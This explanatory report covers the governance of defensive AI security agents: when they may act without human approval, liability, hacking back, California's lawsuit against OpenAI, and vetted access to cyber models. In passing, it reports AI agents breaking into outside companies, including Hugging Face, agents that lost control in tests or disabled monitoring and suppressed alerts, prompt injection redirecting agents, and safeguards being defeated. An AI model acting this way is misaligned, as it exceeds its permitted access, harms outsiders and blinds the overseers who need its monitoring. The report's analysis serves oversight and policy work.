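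Parnes (2026) nevertheless argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that victims remain dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in at least one respect, because a victim can use a reporting channel only if it notices the intrusion and knows whose agent was responsible. The first two victims that Anthropic reached after its models' break-ins had noticed nothing. The practices are also voluntary, so a victim cannot count on a company to follow them.

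The three agencies' definition of a "control incident" leaves another gap because it covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take, and it treats prompt injection as an instruction. If an intruder used prompt injection to make the laptop agent attack another company, the attack would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident but would not primarily count as a control incident. A company that used only the new definition to decide what to report would miss one of the most likely ways its agent could harm an outsider.

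**A named responsible person** gives the accountant someone to complain to and the analyst someone to consult. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that an organisation's policies define legal accountability and risk ownership, but they do not require the organisation to name one person. Protected logs and a separate identity for each agent make responsibility easier to trace, because they can show which agent disconnected the laptop and who gave it permission. The responsible person also needs enough time, knowledge and authority to do the job, including, at a minimum, the power to narrow the agent's permissions and switch it off.

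### The "control deficit"

Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point argue that agents' abilities are growing faster than people's means of controlling them. They call this gap a "control deficit" and attribute it to four problems that reinforce one another.

Agents have technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to prompt injection and decisions that people can't easily explain. These give operators good reason not to trust agents, so organisations delay using them. Policymakers then have little experience to base rules on, and the rules end up too strict or too loose. Without good rules, attackers benefit from advances in AI as readily as defenders do. Their attacks pressure defenders to deploy agents before anyone has fixed the weaknesses, which starts the cycle again.

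Dotterrer and colleagues add that one person can launch an automated attack with little infrastructure, while a defensive agent has to work with an organisation's existing systems and staff. The laptop agent needs a scope, credentials, protected logs and a responsible person before its first case, and an attacker needs none of these.

Defenders are under pressure, and Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports two official US advisories about it in a single week. Official standards are progressing slowly. NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to different uses of AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October, includes plans for both single agents and groups of agents. But according to the January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), the volume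 on agents is planned for release last, and NIST does not expect the series to be final until 2027. Lazer and colleagues also observe that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or under human supervision.

The evidence that the gap is widening is less clear. Dotterrer and three colleagues based their argument on published research, their own experience and the views of anonymous experts, all of which they discussed in weekly meetings over three months. They call their analysis interpretive and do not measure the gap. They also say the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude was "fully automated", although people made its main decisions.

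Some controls have also improved quickly. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that getting leading models to answer questions about biological misuse took experts 40 times as much effort as it had six months earlier. The institute still defeated the safeguards of every model it tested. The paper offers no common scale for comparing these gains in control with the gains in capability.

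The cycle may also be easier to break than the paper suggests. Dotterrer and colleagues think that good rules require experience, and that organisations will not gain experience until they trust agents. But a company can start with an agent that only reads logs, which requires much less trust than one that can disconnect laptops. It can then learn how often the agent is wrong before giving it more power. Operators should distrust an unreliable agent, so low trust is not a problem in itself. They need evidence to decide when to rely on an agent.

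### Does following the guidance reduce incidents?

Nobody appears to have measured whether organisations that follow the Five Eyes guidance have fewer incidents. The agencies published it only seven months ago and included no trial or comparison. They based their recommendations on established security practice and on known weaknesses in agents.

Some evidence supports individual controls. Checks against separate approval records stopped every unsafe action in the NetInjectBench experiment, and a sandbox stopped the AgentWorm attack. But each experiment tested one control against one type of attack, so they do not show how the full set of controls would perform in a working company, where staff misconfigure systems and make exceptions.

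The case is strongest for controls that work whatever the model does. An expired credential should fail whether the agent is mistaken, under an intruder's influence or persisting with its task. Instructions and safety training depend more on the model's behaviour, which is harder to predict. A company with little time should therefore start with permissions, isolation and protected logs.

Simply comparing companies that follow the guidance with those that do not would be misleading. Companies that follow it probably have larger security teams. They may also report more incidents, because with good logs they notice more of what their agents do.

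A company that runs many agents could produce better evidence by introducing a control for a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the results. Serious incidents may be too rare to compare, so the company could also count near-misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that could easily have become incidents. The agencies recommend that each organisation set its own criteria for near-misses and score their severity, but they list severity scores among the areas that need more work. Until companies use similar definitions, it will be difficult to combine their results.

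The comparison should also include intrusions that agents miss or contain too late, because extra checks give a fast attacker more time. If the laptop agent waits until morning for a credential, it will not cause an incident itself, but the intruder may have the company's data by then.

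## When may a defensive agent act without human approval, and who answers for it?

A company can reasonably let a defensive agent act without approval when waiting would probably do more harm than a mistake and somebody can undo the action quickly. US and Australian advice nearly agrees on this, although the main documents appear to contradict each other. The law is less settled on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

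### Ask first or act first?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners want people to approve an agent's high-impact actions and to check any action, such as resetting a system, where an error would do serious harm. The agent's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this itself could classify a drastic action as minor.

The FBI notice of 5 December seems to recommend the opposite. Under its recommendations, "core containment actions", such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, would run automatically, and security staff would review them afterwards.

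The FBI's reason is speed. *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide from its Countershift programme, cites figures from security companies. One company reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another reported that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated.

If an agent asks for permission at 3 a.m. and gets an answer at 8 a.m., it would act hours too late. An analyst who answers within five minutes would usually be in time, so these figures support quick decisions but only sometimes automatic ones. CISA's advice to decide beforehand who may carry out containment is a middle position that avoids a debate during the attack but still requires someone to be available at any hour.

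### Sorting actions by impact and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) does a lot to reconcile the two sides. It asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" but accepts autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. The FBI guide likewise advises organisations to start with narrow, reversible protections, and it leaves decisions on any action that could interrupt an essential service to whoever has authority over that service.

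Applied to some common responses, these criteria suggest roughly the following division:

| Action | Impact if wrong | Reversible? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's open session | Low | Yes, the user signs in again | Software |
| Isolate one ordinary laptop | Low | Yes, apart from lost work | Software, within limits |
| Revoke a credential that other software uses | Depends on the software | Yes, but services may stop in the meantime | Software, if somebody has checked what depends on it |
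| Take a customer portal offline | High | Yes | The person responsible for the portal |
| Restore a server from an old backup | High | Often not, because newer data may be lost | A person |

The third row poses a problem for the FBI, which treats revoking credentials as basic containment. Revoking a payroll system's credential might stop everybody's pay, a much wider disruption than revoking one employee's password. The FBI partly addresses this in its guide by asking organisations to map which systems and suppliers depend on a service before they restrict it.

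Reversibility also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. An agent can reconnect a laptop in seconds, but a wrongly isolated machine in an empty office may stay offline all weekend. The FBI guide recommends setting a review time for each automatic protection and deciding which ones can expire on their own.

Read literally, the Australian advice still requires approval to isolate a laptop, because isolation changes the laptop's state. The sensible reading is that advance approval is enough for small, reversible actions, because otherwise the directorate's exception for preapproved actions would cover almost nothing useful.

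The FBI wants containment to happen automatically, but its notice also says that any internal system that reads untrusted outside information must be unable to change records or system settings without human validation. A defensive agent reads logs that attackers have partly written, and isolating a machine normally means changing a setting, so under this rule the agent could not do it without human approval.

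The two recommendations are compatible if a fixed rule triggers the containment. The FBI guide describes this kind of playbook, in which actions run when "predefined conditions are met". The FBI has therefore asked for automatic containment without endorsing agents that choose containment actions using their own judgement, which is the concern in the Five Eyes guidance.

### Weighing delay against error

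The harm that waiting could cause also matters, so impact and reversibility do not settle every case. Kott describes the choice as balancing the risk that an agent harms a friendly computer against the losses if it does nothing. A simple rule makes this comparison explicit.

Suppose an agent can either act at once or ask a person who would decide correctly. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is right, *L* the loss from waiting for an answer if it is right, and *C* the cost of acting if it is wrong. When the alert is right, the person would order the same action, so asking costs only the delay. When the alert is wrong, the person would refuse, so asking avoids the mistake. The agent should act at once if:

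p × L > (1 − p) × C

The figures below are illustrative:

| Action | p | L | C | p × L | (1 − p) × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 0.9 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $45,000 | $200 | Act at once |
| Shut down a substation | 0.9 | $50,000 | $2 million | $45,000 | $200,000 | Ask first |

The same rule can be written as a minimum confidence, p > C / (C + L). The agent should isolate the laptop if the alert has more than about a 4% chance of being right, but it would need to be nearly 98% sure before shutting down the substation.

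The results change with the loss from waiting. If an attacker could destroy the substation's equipment before anyone answered, *L* might be $20 million, and the rule would strongly favour an immediate shutdown. For the laptop, if an analyst is always on duty and the delay costs only $200, the comparison becomes $180 against $200, and the agent should ask. A company can therefore reduce its need for autonomous agents by paying for a night shift, although small companies may not be able to afford one.

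### What breaks the rule

The rule requires an estimate of *p*, which is easy to confuse with the detector's accuracy. Suppose a company records 10,000 events a day and ten are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 109 alerts, of which nine are right. Any one alert then has about an 8% chance of being right, although the detector might be sold as 99% accurate.

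Isolating laptops still passes the test at 8%, since the threshold is 4%. But the company would cut off about 100 innocent employees a day, so it would do better to fix the detector.

For drastic actions, a small error in *p* can change whether the agent should act without approval. Under the rule, an agent that is 98% sure of an attack on the substation should shut the substation down. If the true probability is 95%, the expected cost of error is $100,000 against an expected benefit of $47,500, and the agent should ask first. Telling 95% from 98% would take hundreds of past alerts of the same kind, and few grid operators have experienced that many attacks.

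The right value of *p* can also change over time. The FBI advises organisations to investigate the internet addresses on its lists before blocking them, because cloud companies may have since reassigned them to harmless customers. A match with a listed address could therefore go from good to poor evidence of an attack within two months.

Attackers are a bigger problem, because they can cause false alarms on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about malicious inputs designed to make AI systems misclassify data in critical security settings. An attacker who knows what triggers containment might use that trigger to make a company shut down its own systems. Older security measures have the same weakness. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone can lock out the owner.

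Applying the rule to each action separately makes this worse. Isolating one laptop by mistake costs $2,000, but isolating 500 may cost far more than $1 million because the company can no longer operate. Each isolation could pass the test even when isolating all 500 is a terrible decision.

A limit on the total number of isolations prevents this, but an attacker could use up the limit with false alarms before starting the real attack. The agent should therefore call a person when it nears the limit. An attacker who wants to avoid human attention then has a reason not to trigger too many alarms.

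A company may also leave out costs that fall on other people. If a wrong shutdown costs a utility $100,000 and its customers $1.9 million, a utility that counts only its own losses will shut the substation down much too readily. Liability law can correct this by making the utility pay for at least some of the customers' losses.

### Grades of autonomy and the "governance latency gap"

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of the Australian government's AI standard, accepts either a "human-in-the-loop" or a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement for supervising agents. A person in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can interrupt. The agency also wants people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

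A person watching an agent can intervene only if the action is slow enough to interrupt. An analyst can stop an agent that isolates one machine a minute, but not one that isolates 40 machines in a second. The analyst can only review the faster agent's action afterwards, even if the policy calls this something else.

Yazdinejad and colleagues focus on actions too fast for either kind of supervision. They call it a "governance latency gap" when safe operation requires action faster than human judgement, authorisation or accountability processes can work. Their example is an electricity grid that has to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

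Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish three levels of autonomy: playbooks, systems that adapt within tight constraints, and fully agentic systems. They argue that governance has to change before fully agentic systems become common, because each step toward full autonomy moves more of the decision from the operator on duty to the people who designed the system.

According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, most existing rules assume that an accountable person makes each decision, that people handle escalation, that others can understand a decision as it is made, and that its effects stay within one jurisdiction. They find that the main frameworks from the G7, the OECD and the UN contain suitable values but few practical limits for defence at machine speed.

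### The power-grid case

To test those assumptions, Yazdinejad and colleagues imagine a defence system that monitors a substation's control data and network traffic. It detects what look like malicious commands to the protection relays, the devices that disconnect equipment during a fault. Within milliseconds, it isolates the affected parts of the network, reroutes control traffic, blocks suspicious outside sources and sets up decoys to mislead the attacker.

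The system may not change the relays' settings or physically switch the power without human authorisation. The decision rule similarly allows containment that has little operational impact and leaves a highly disruptive shutdown to a person. But isolating part of the network without an operator's approval at the time could still contribute to a disruption, possibly in a neighbouring country.

The case is invented, so it is not evidence of how often such trouble would occur. It also makes the problem look newer than it is. For decades, protection relays have disconnected power lines in a fraction of a second, and nobody expects an engineer to approve each disconnection. Engineers choose the settings beforehand, test them and investigate when something goes wrong. The new difficulty is that an agent chooses among several responses, so its designers have more behaviour to predict.

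Yazdinejad and colleagues make a strong case for letting defensive agents act without human approval in parts of a power grid, but few security decisions are that urgent. According to FBI figures, most intruders in an office network need minutes or hours, which is often enough time to ask someone. A company should not use the power grid argument to justify skipping approval for actions on an office server.

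### Four principles for machine-speed defence

Yazdinejad and colleagues propose four principles:

1. **Policy rules constrain autonomous action.** An "autonomy envelope" lists the actions the system may take, the assets it may never touch, how long an action may last without renewal and what happens if the system fails.
2. **The system escalates to a person at set thresholds.** Triggers include effects on another organisation, wider blocking and the use of deception.
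3. **Third parties can audit decisions.** Protected records connect each event to the system's assessment and action, and identify the version of the model and policy in use.
4. **Operators coordinate across borders.** They notify neighbours about effects on them and agree on terms, standards and communication channels beforehand.

The second principle includes a formula that requires the system to escalate and restrict its actions if a time limit runs out, its confidence is too low, or the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high.

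This approach is easier to apply than the decision rule because nobody has to assign a value to every outcome. But it doesn't account for the harm caused by waiting, so an action that crosses the risk threshold goes to a person even if the delay would be disastrous. Yazdinejad and colleagues allow the system to switch to a safe mode with reduced authority instead of stopping, so the quality of that safe mode matters a great deal.

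The proposal also includes ways to judge whether the principles are working. For escalation, operators would measure how often the system asks unnecessarily and how often it fails to ask when it should. The proposal leaves the threshold values to operators and regulators, and it has not yet been tested in practice.

### Is approval in advance still human control?

According to the FBI guide, people remain responsible for automatic containment because they make the choices in advance. Kott goes further and argues that human intervention in real time may increase the harm. He compares the defensive agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. A passenger who grabs the wheel may well do worse than the car, and he thinks a person is even less likely to improve on a cyber agent because events happen too quickly and involve too much data.

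Kott would have people shape the agent before it acts by choosing its goals, training examples and limits. They could then watch how it behaves and change those goals and limits when things are calmer.

His analogy suits the case he had in mind, a vehicle under attack with its radio jammed, but it is weaker for an ordinary company. A passenger has about a second to react, while an analyst may have ten minutes and may know something the agent does not, such as that the suspicious traffic is a data transfer planned for that night. Kott accepts that the answer in the car depends on whether the person or the machine is more likely to avoid the collision.

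Approving an agent's actions in advance gives a manager real control when the manager can foresee what those actions might be. A manager who lets an agent isolate any of 200 listed laptops for up to an hour knows roughly what could happen, but one who authorises it to "contain threats" has approved actions that nobody has thought of yet. Yazdinejad and colleagues similarly treat an incomplete autonomy envelope as a failure of governance.

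Even a precise approval can become outdated, because a laptop that was unimportant in March may be running the company's payroll by June. The approval should expire unless somebody renews it, as the agent's credentials do.

The FBI guide recommends testing whether people have the control they think they have. In an approved test, an automatic protection should take effect and notify someone, and the named person should then undo it. An exercise should also show that a deputy can decide when the usual approver is unavailable. These tests require few resources and would expose a common weakness, where the only person who knows how to reverse an action is unavailable.

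### When approval is too hurried to help

Requiring approval for every action does not guarantee control either. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about oversight fatigue and overreliance on AI. An analyst who receives 60 requests an hour has one minute to read the evidence and decide on each. If the agent is usually right, the analyst may start approving everything.

The decision rule assumed that the person always decides correctly. To drop that assumption, let *r* be the share of false alarms that the person approves by mistake. Asking now prevents only the remaining mistakes, so the agent should act at once if:

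p × L > (1 − p) × (1 − r) × C

If an overloaded operator approves every real alarm and 80% of the false ones, the expected benefit of asking about the substation falls from $200,000 to $40,000. That is less than the $45,000 expected cost of delay, so under the rule, the agent should shut the substation down without approval.

The company should instead repair the approval step, which has become almost useless, by giving the operator more time, better evidence and fewer requests. If *r* reached 100%, asking for approval would only cause delay.

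A company can estimate *r* by mixing known false alarms into the requests and counting how many the analysts approve. The directorate also suggests asking vendors how their products prevent automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily) and whether the design encourages analysts to question what they see.

Letting software take small, reversible actions with advance approval also gives analysts more time to review major ones carefully. An analyst who no longer has to approve 50 laptop isolations a night can spend 20 minutes on the one request that could stop a hospital's computers.

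Hurried approval can be unfair as well as ineffective. The employee who approved the action will be named in the log and may be blamed for a decision they had no realistic chance to examine.

### Operator, vendor or developer?

The Australian Signals Directorate says the human defender should remain accountable for outcomes. This is a sensible management rule because it discourages people from blaming the software, but it doesn't determine who must compensate an injured outsider. Yazdinejad and colleagues expect responsibility to spread across designers, operators, vendors and owners when no person chose the action at the time.

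SANS, a security training organisation, said in its newsletter after the Hugging Face break-in that courts and regulators had not yet settled who is liable when one organisation's AI attacks another. It advised security chiefs to discuss their exposure with their lawyers before the first test case.

Although there is no test case, ordinary negligence and contract law still applies, and courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

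Suppose a defensive agent wrongly disconnects hundreds of machines and interrupts a service that other companies need. Responsibility should depend on why it happened:

- The **operator** is the company that deployed the agent. It has the most to answer for if it gave the agent power over every machine when the task involved one, or ignored earlier mistakes.
- The **vendor** that sold the agent is more to blame if it released an update without proper testing or exaggerated what the product could safely do.
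- The **developer** of the underlying model is usually further from the harm, because it may not know how the vendor uses the model. Its position is worse if it knew that the model tended to ignore limits and did not warn anybody.

More than one party may be at fault, and a contract may shift the cost between them. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike failure at about $500 million. When Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of Delta's lawsuit to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence. A company that buys a defensive agent could face a similar gap between its losses and what the vendor has agreed to pay.

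A new EU directive on defective products will make some claims easier. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damage to private property, so a business could not use it to recover a day of lost sales, the most likely result of a faulty containment action.

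### Acting inside other people's systems

A defensive agent may trace stolen data to an outside server and be able to break in and delete the data. Doing so would be a form of "hacking back", which a company generally cannot authorise, however carefully it has assessed the consequences.

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It has no exception for victims trying to recover stolen data. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also prohibits unauthorised access. In 2015, Congress authorised US companies to take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with consent, but excluded measures that give unauthorised access to somebody else's system or substantially harm it. A bill first introduced in 2017 would have allowed some victims to hack back, but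 it did not become law.

Human approval of the break-in makes no difference, because a security manager can consent only for their own company and not for the server's owner, who may be another victim. The decision rule does not help either, because it compares costs and does not take consent into account.

Agents weaken the overall case for hacking back because they can repeat a mistaken identification on many machines very quickly. Supporters reasonably complain that police may take weeks to respond, while the stolen data may be gone within an hour. An agent that acted immediately could sometimes prevent serious harm, but it could also destroy evidence, provoke the attacker or identify the wrong server, whose innocent owner would have had no say in the decision.

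Even the US government sought a court's permission for a limited operation of this type. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used a warrant to remove attackers' backdoors from hundreds of mail servers in the United States without first asking the owners. A judge decided in advance what the FBI could touch, and the FBI did not patch the servers or search them for other malware. The operation was a much more restrained version of what the Welchia worm did in 2003.

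The harder legal case is an agent that enters an outside system against its owner's instructions. Anti-hacking laws usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and the owner may have intended the agent to stay inside the owner's network. A prosecutor might therefore struggle to prove a crime, but the victim could still argue that the owner was negligent. If the owner had seen the agent leave the network before, both a criminal charge and a negligence claim would be harder to defend against.

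Deception is less of a problem if it stays on the defender's own network, because a decoy server that wastes an intruder's time does not enter anyone else's computer. Yazdinejad and colleagues still want deception to trigger escalation to a person, since it could affect a crisis in ways the system cannot judge.

### Effects across borders

An agent can harm people in another country without entering their computers. Blocking a range of internet addresses may cut off a foreign supplier, and isolating equipment on one grid may disturb a neighbouring grid. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that a neighbouring state could see such an action as hostile, especially during a crisis and before diplomats can talk.

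International rules do not deal well with defensive agents that cause harm in another country. UN discussions of cyber conflict focus on what states do and intend, but a power grid and its agent may belong to a private company, and no one may have intended the effects abroad. It may be unclear whether the victim should complain to a government or sue the company, and in which country's courts.

Requiring human approval would not necessarily prevent harm. On 4 November 2006, a German grid operator switched off a high-voltage line over the River Ems so that a cruise ship could pass safely. People had planned and approved the disconnection, but brought it forward without coordinating properly with neighbouring operators. Other lines overloaded, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households in several countries lost power.

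That failure supports the fourth principle proposed by Yazdinejad and colleagues. Operators need to know how an action will affect their neighbours and to agree beforehand on what each may do alone. A defensive agent that acts in milliseconds has no time to consult the neighbours, so its envelope must include limits they have already accepted.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important legal case so far concerns agents that OpenAI was testing, not a defensive product. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

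Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community or many people share.

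Both claims concern what OpenAI did and what it told the public, so the court doesn't have to decide what the agents intended. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. OpenAI's staff had noticed some of the agents' forbidden behaviour weeks earlier, which supports his argument, although it is easier to foresee that agents might misbehave than to foresee an attack on a particular company.

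The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, they could be damaging, depending on what the undisclosed incidents involved. An agent that briefly exceeded a limit inside a sealed test is very different from one that attacked an outsider.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

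Anthropic has had similar incidents, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI. That is a limited defence, because a company should have prepared for a risk that the whole industry knows about. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

Using a company's disclosures against it could discourage other companies from looking for incidents or recording them. The state can answer that it objects to the incidents OpenAI did not disclose. A court could reduce the problem by treating prompt, complete disclosure as evidence of reasonable care.

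The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. According to Xinhua, it also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, restitution of money or property OpenAI improperly obtained, and any profits from the alleged violations. The total would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. A single violation would cost the two defendants $5,000 together, but the sum could be enormous if the court counted every misleading statement to every customer.

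If the state wins, companies that sell or use defensive agents in California will have to be more careful about what they promise. A vendor that advertises human oversight might face a similar claim if its customers' analysts approve requests every few seconds without reading them. The case is much less likely to establish who pays the victims. Restitution here concerns what OpenAI gained, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover what it spent on investigating and repairing the damage.

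## Who should get access to the most capable cyber agents and to research on them?

Staged access means releasing a capable model or tool first, or only, to users its developer has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their strongest cyber models this way. This is well justified while defenders can use the extra time to repair software, but less so if the restrictions last too long or exclude people who need protection. Researchers who build dangerous software must similarly decide how much of it to publish.

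### Why vet users at all?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. A developer that applies one rule to everyone either obstructs honest security teams by blocking such requests or helps attackers by allowing them. Vetting users lets the developer answer the same request differently depending on who sends it.

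Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this with banks' checks on their customers. A bank ties each account to a real identity, finds out what the customer does and watches for odd transactions. The comparison is good, except that a bank can see where the money goes. An AI company sees the requests and the model's answers, but it may not see what the user does with them.

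### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic chose the participants itself when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. According to hugobowne's *Project Glasswing*, a summary of the model's safety documentation, automated classifiers monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block anything.

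In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Security teams apply for a tier based on the work they do. The models on general sale block most cyber work. Approved users face fewer blocks, but the higher tiers require stronger proof of identity and better security. Some uses stay off limits to everyone. Cycode, a security company in the programme, gives mass data theft and writing ransomware as examples.

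Approval for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program applies to a single account, not to every account a person or company holds. In an e-mail to one successful applicant, Anthropic said it had unblocked basic penetration testing for one account and asked for a separate application for any other (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026).

Participants must also let Anthropic keep records of their use. A Korean summary of the October rules, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), adds that users in the lowest tier have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords programs use to connect to a model.

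TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic describes the restricted Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, but without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. Vetting therefore controls who gets the model without those safeguards, and an attacker who could defeat them in Fable would have much less need to pass the vetting.

### OpenAI's programme

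OpenAI began a pilot in February and relied more on identity checks than on choosing partners to decide who got access. By April it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). People who passed an identity check got existing models with fewer obstacles to security work. Those willing to prove more about themselves could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer requests.

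OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. The Stack reported the introduction of two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security, which members may use to develop and test exploits with authorisation. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* recommends that most companies start with Blue.

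OpenAI added another restriction for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of approved customers because of what it could do in the wrong hands. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber risk "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber. The new model solved 48.5% of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Its predecessor solved 32.1%.

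OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce accidents like the one in July, but it does much less to stop a dishonest user, because that user would set the scope.

The main tiers in early December 2026 are:

| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Monitoring, incident response and malware analysis |
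| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that deal with Anthropic directly | Work that needs the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Defensive work with general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations with separate approval | Finding flaws and testing exploits with security models |
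| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with further approval | Investigating flaws and checking fixes with OpenAI's strongest security model |

### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause covers new models, so it does not withdraw Fable 5.2.

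Anthropic also delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still says that stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

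In June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It later put such a model on general sale with filters, but the pause suggests that it does not trust those filters for its next models. The pause is a real commercial sacrifice, but it is voluntary, Anthropic decides when it ends, and it does not bind competitors.

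### The case for a head start

If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, attackers have less to do. They need one flaw that works. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and get everybody to install it. A flaw is closed in time only if:

time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start

Suppose attackers will have an equally good model in nine months. If a company finds a flaw in one month, fixes it in three and its customers take four more to install the patch, the patch is in place with a month to spare. If the fix takes six months instead, the patch is two months late. Fixing the flaw two months faster would help customers as much as extending the head start by two months, and it would not require keeping the model from anyone.

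Glasswing's partners found over 100,000 flaws between April and July, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report. But by early November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. When Anthropic (2026) announced a wider programme of help for defenders in October, it conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports the same view among outside experts.

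The time also helps organisations less if they are slow to install updates. A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, as Google's discovery of exploit_agent showed, so releasing one may help attackers target organisations that have not yet installed it.

### How long does the head start last?

Nobody appears to have measured how long the head start will last. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic had an interest in making the matter sound urgent, although it was also predicting the loss of its own commercial lead.

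The defenders' advantage would end if anyone could download an equally capable model, but not if a rival developer restricted access to its own, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. Air and colleagues' replication experiments give a rough idea of how long open-weight models take to catch up. In May 2026 an open-weight Qwen model did far better than Claude Opus 4, a leading closed model from a year earlier, so open-weight models were less than a year behind on that task. However, the targets were easy, and the gap could be longer for finding new flaws in well-defended software.

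An older precedent is GPT-2, an early language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Two recent graduates published a copy of about the same size that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Copying a model costs vastly more today, but far more companies are trying to do it.

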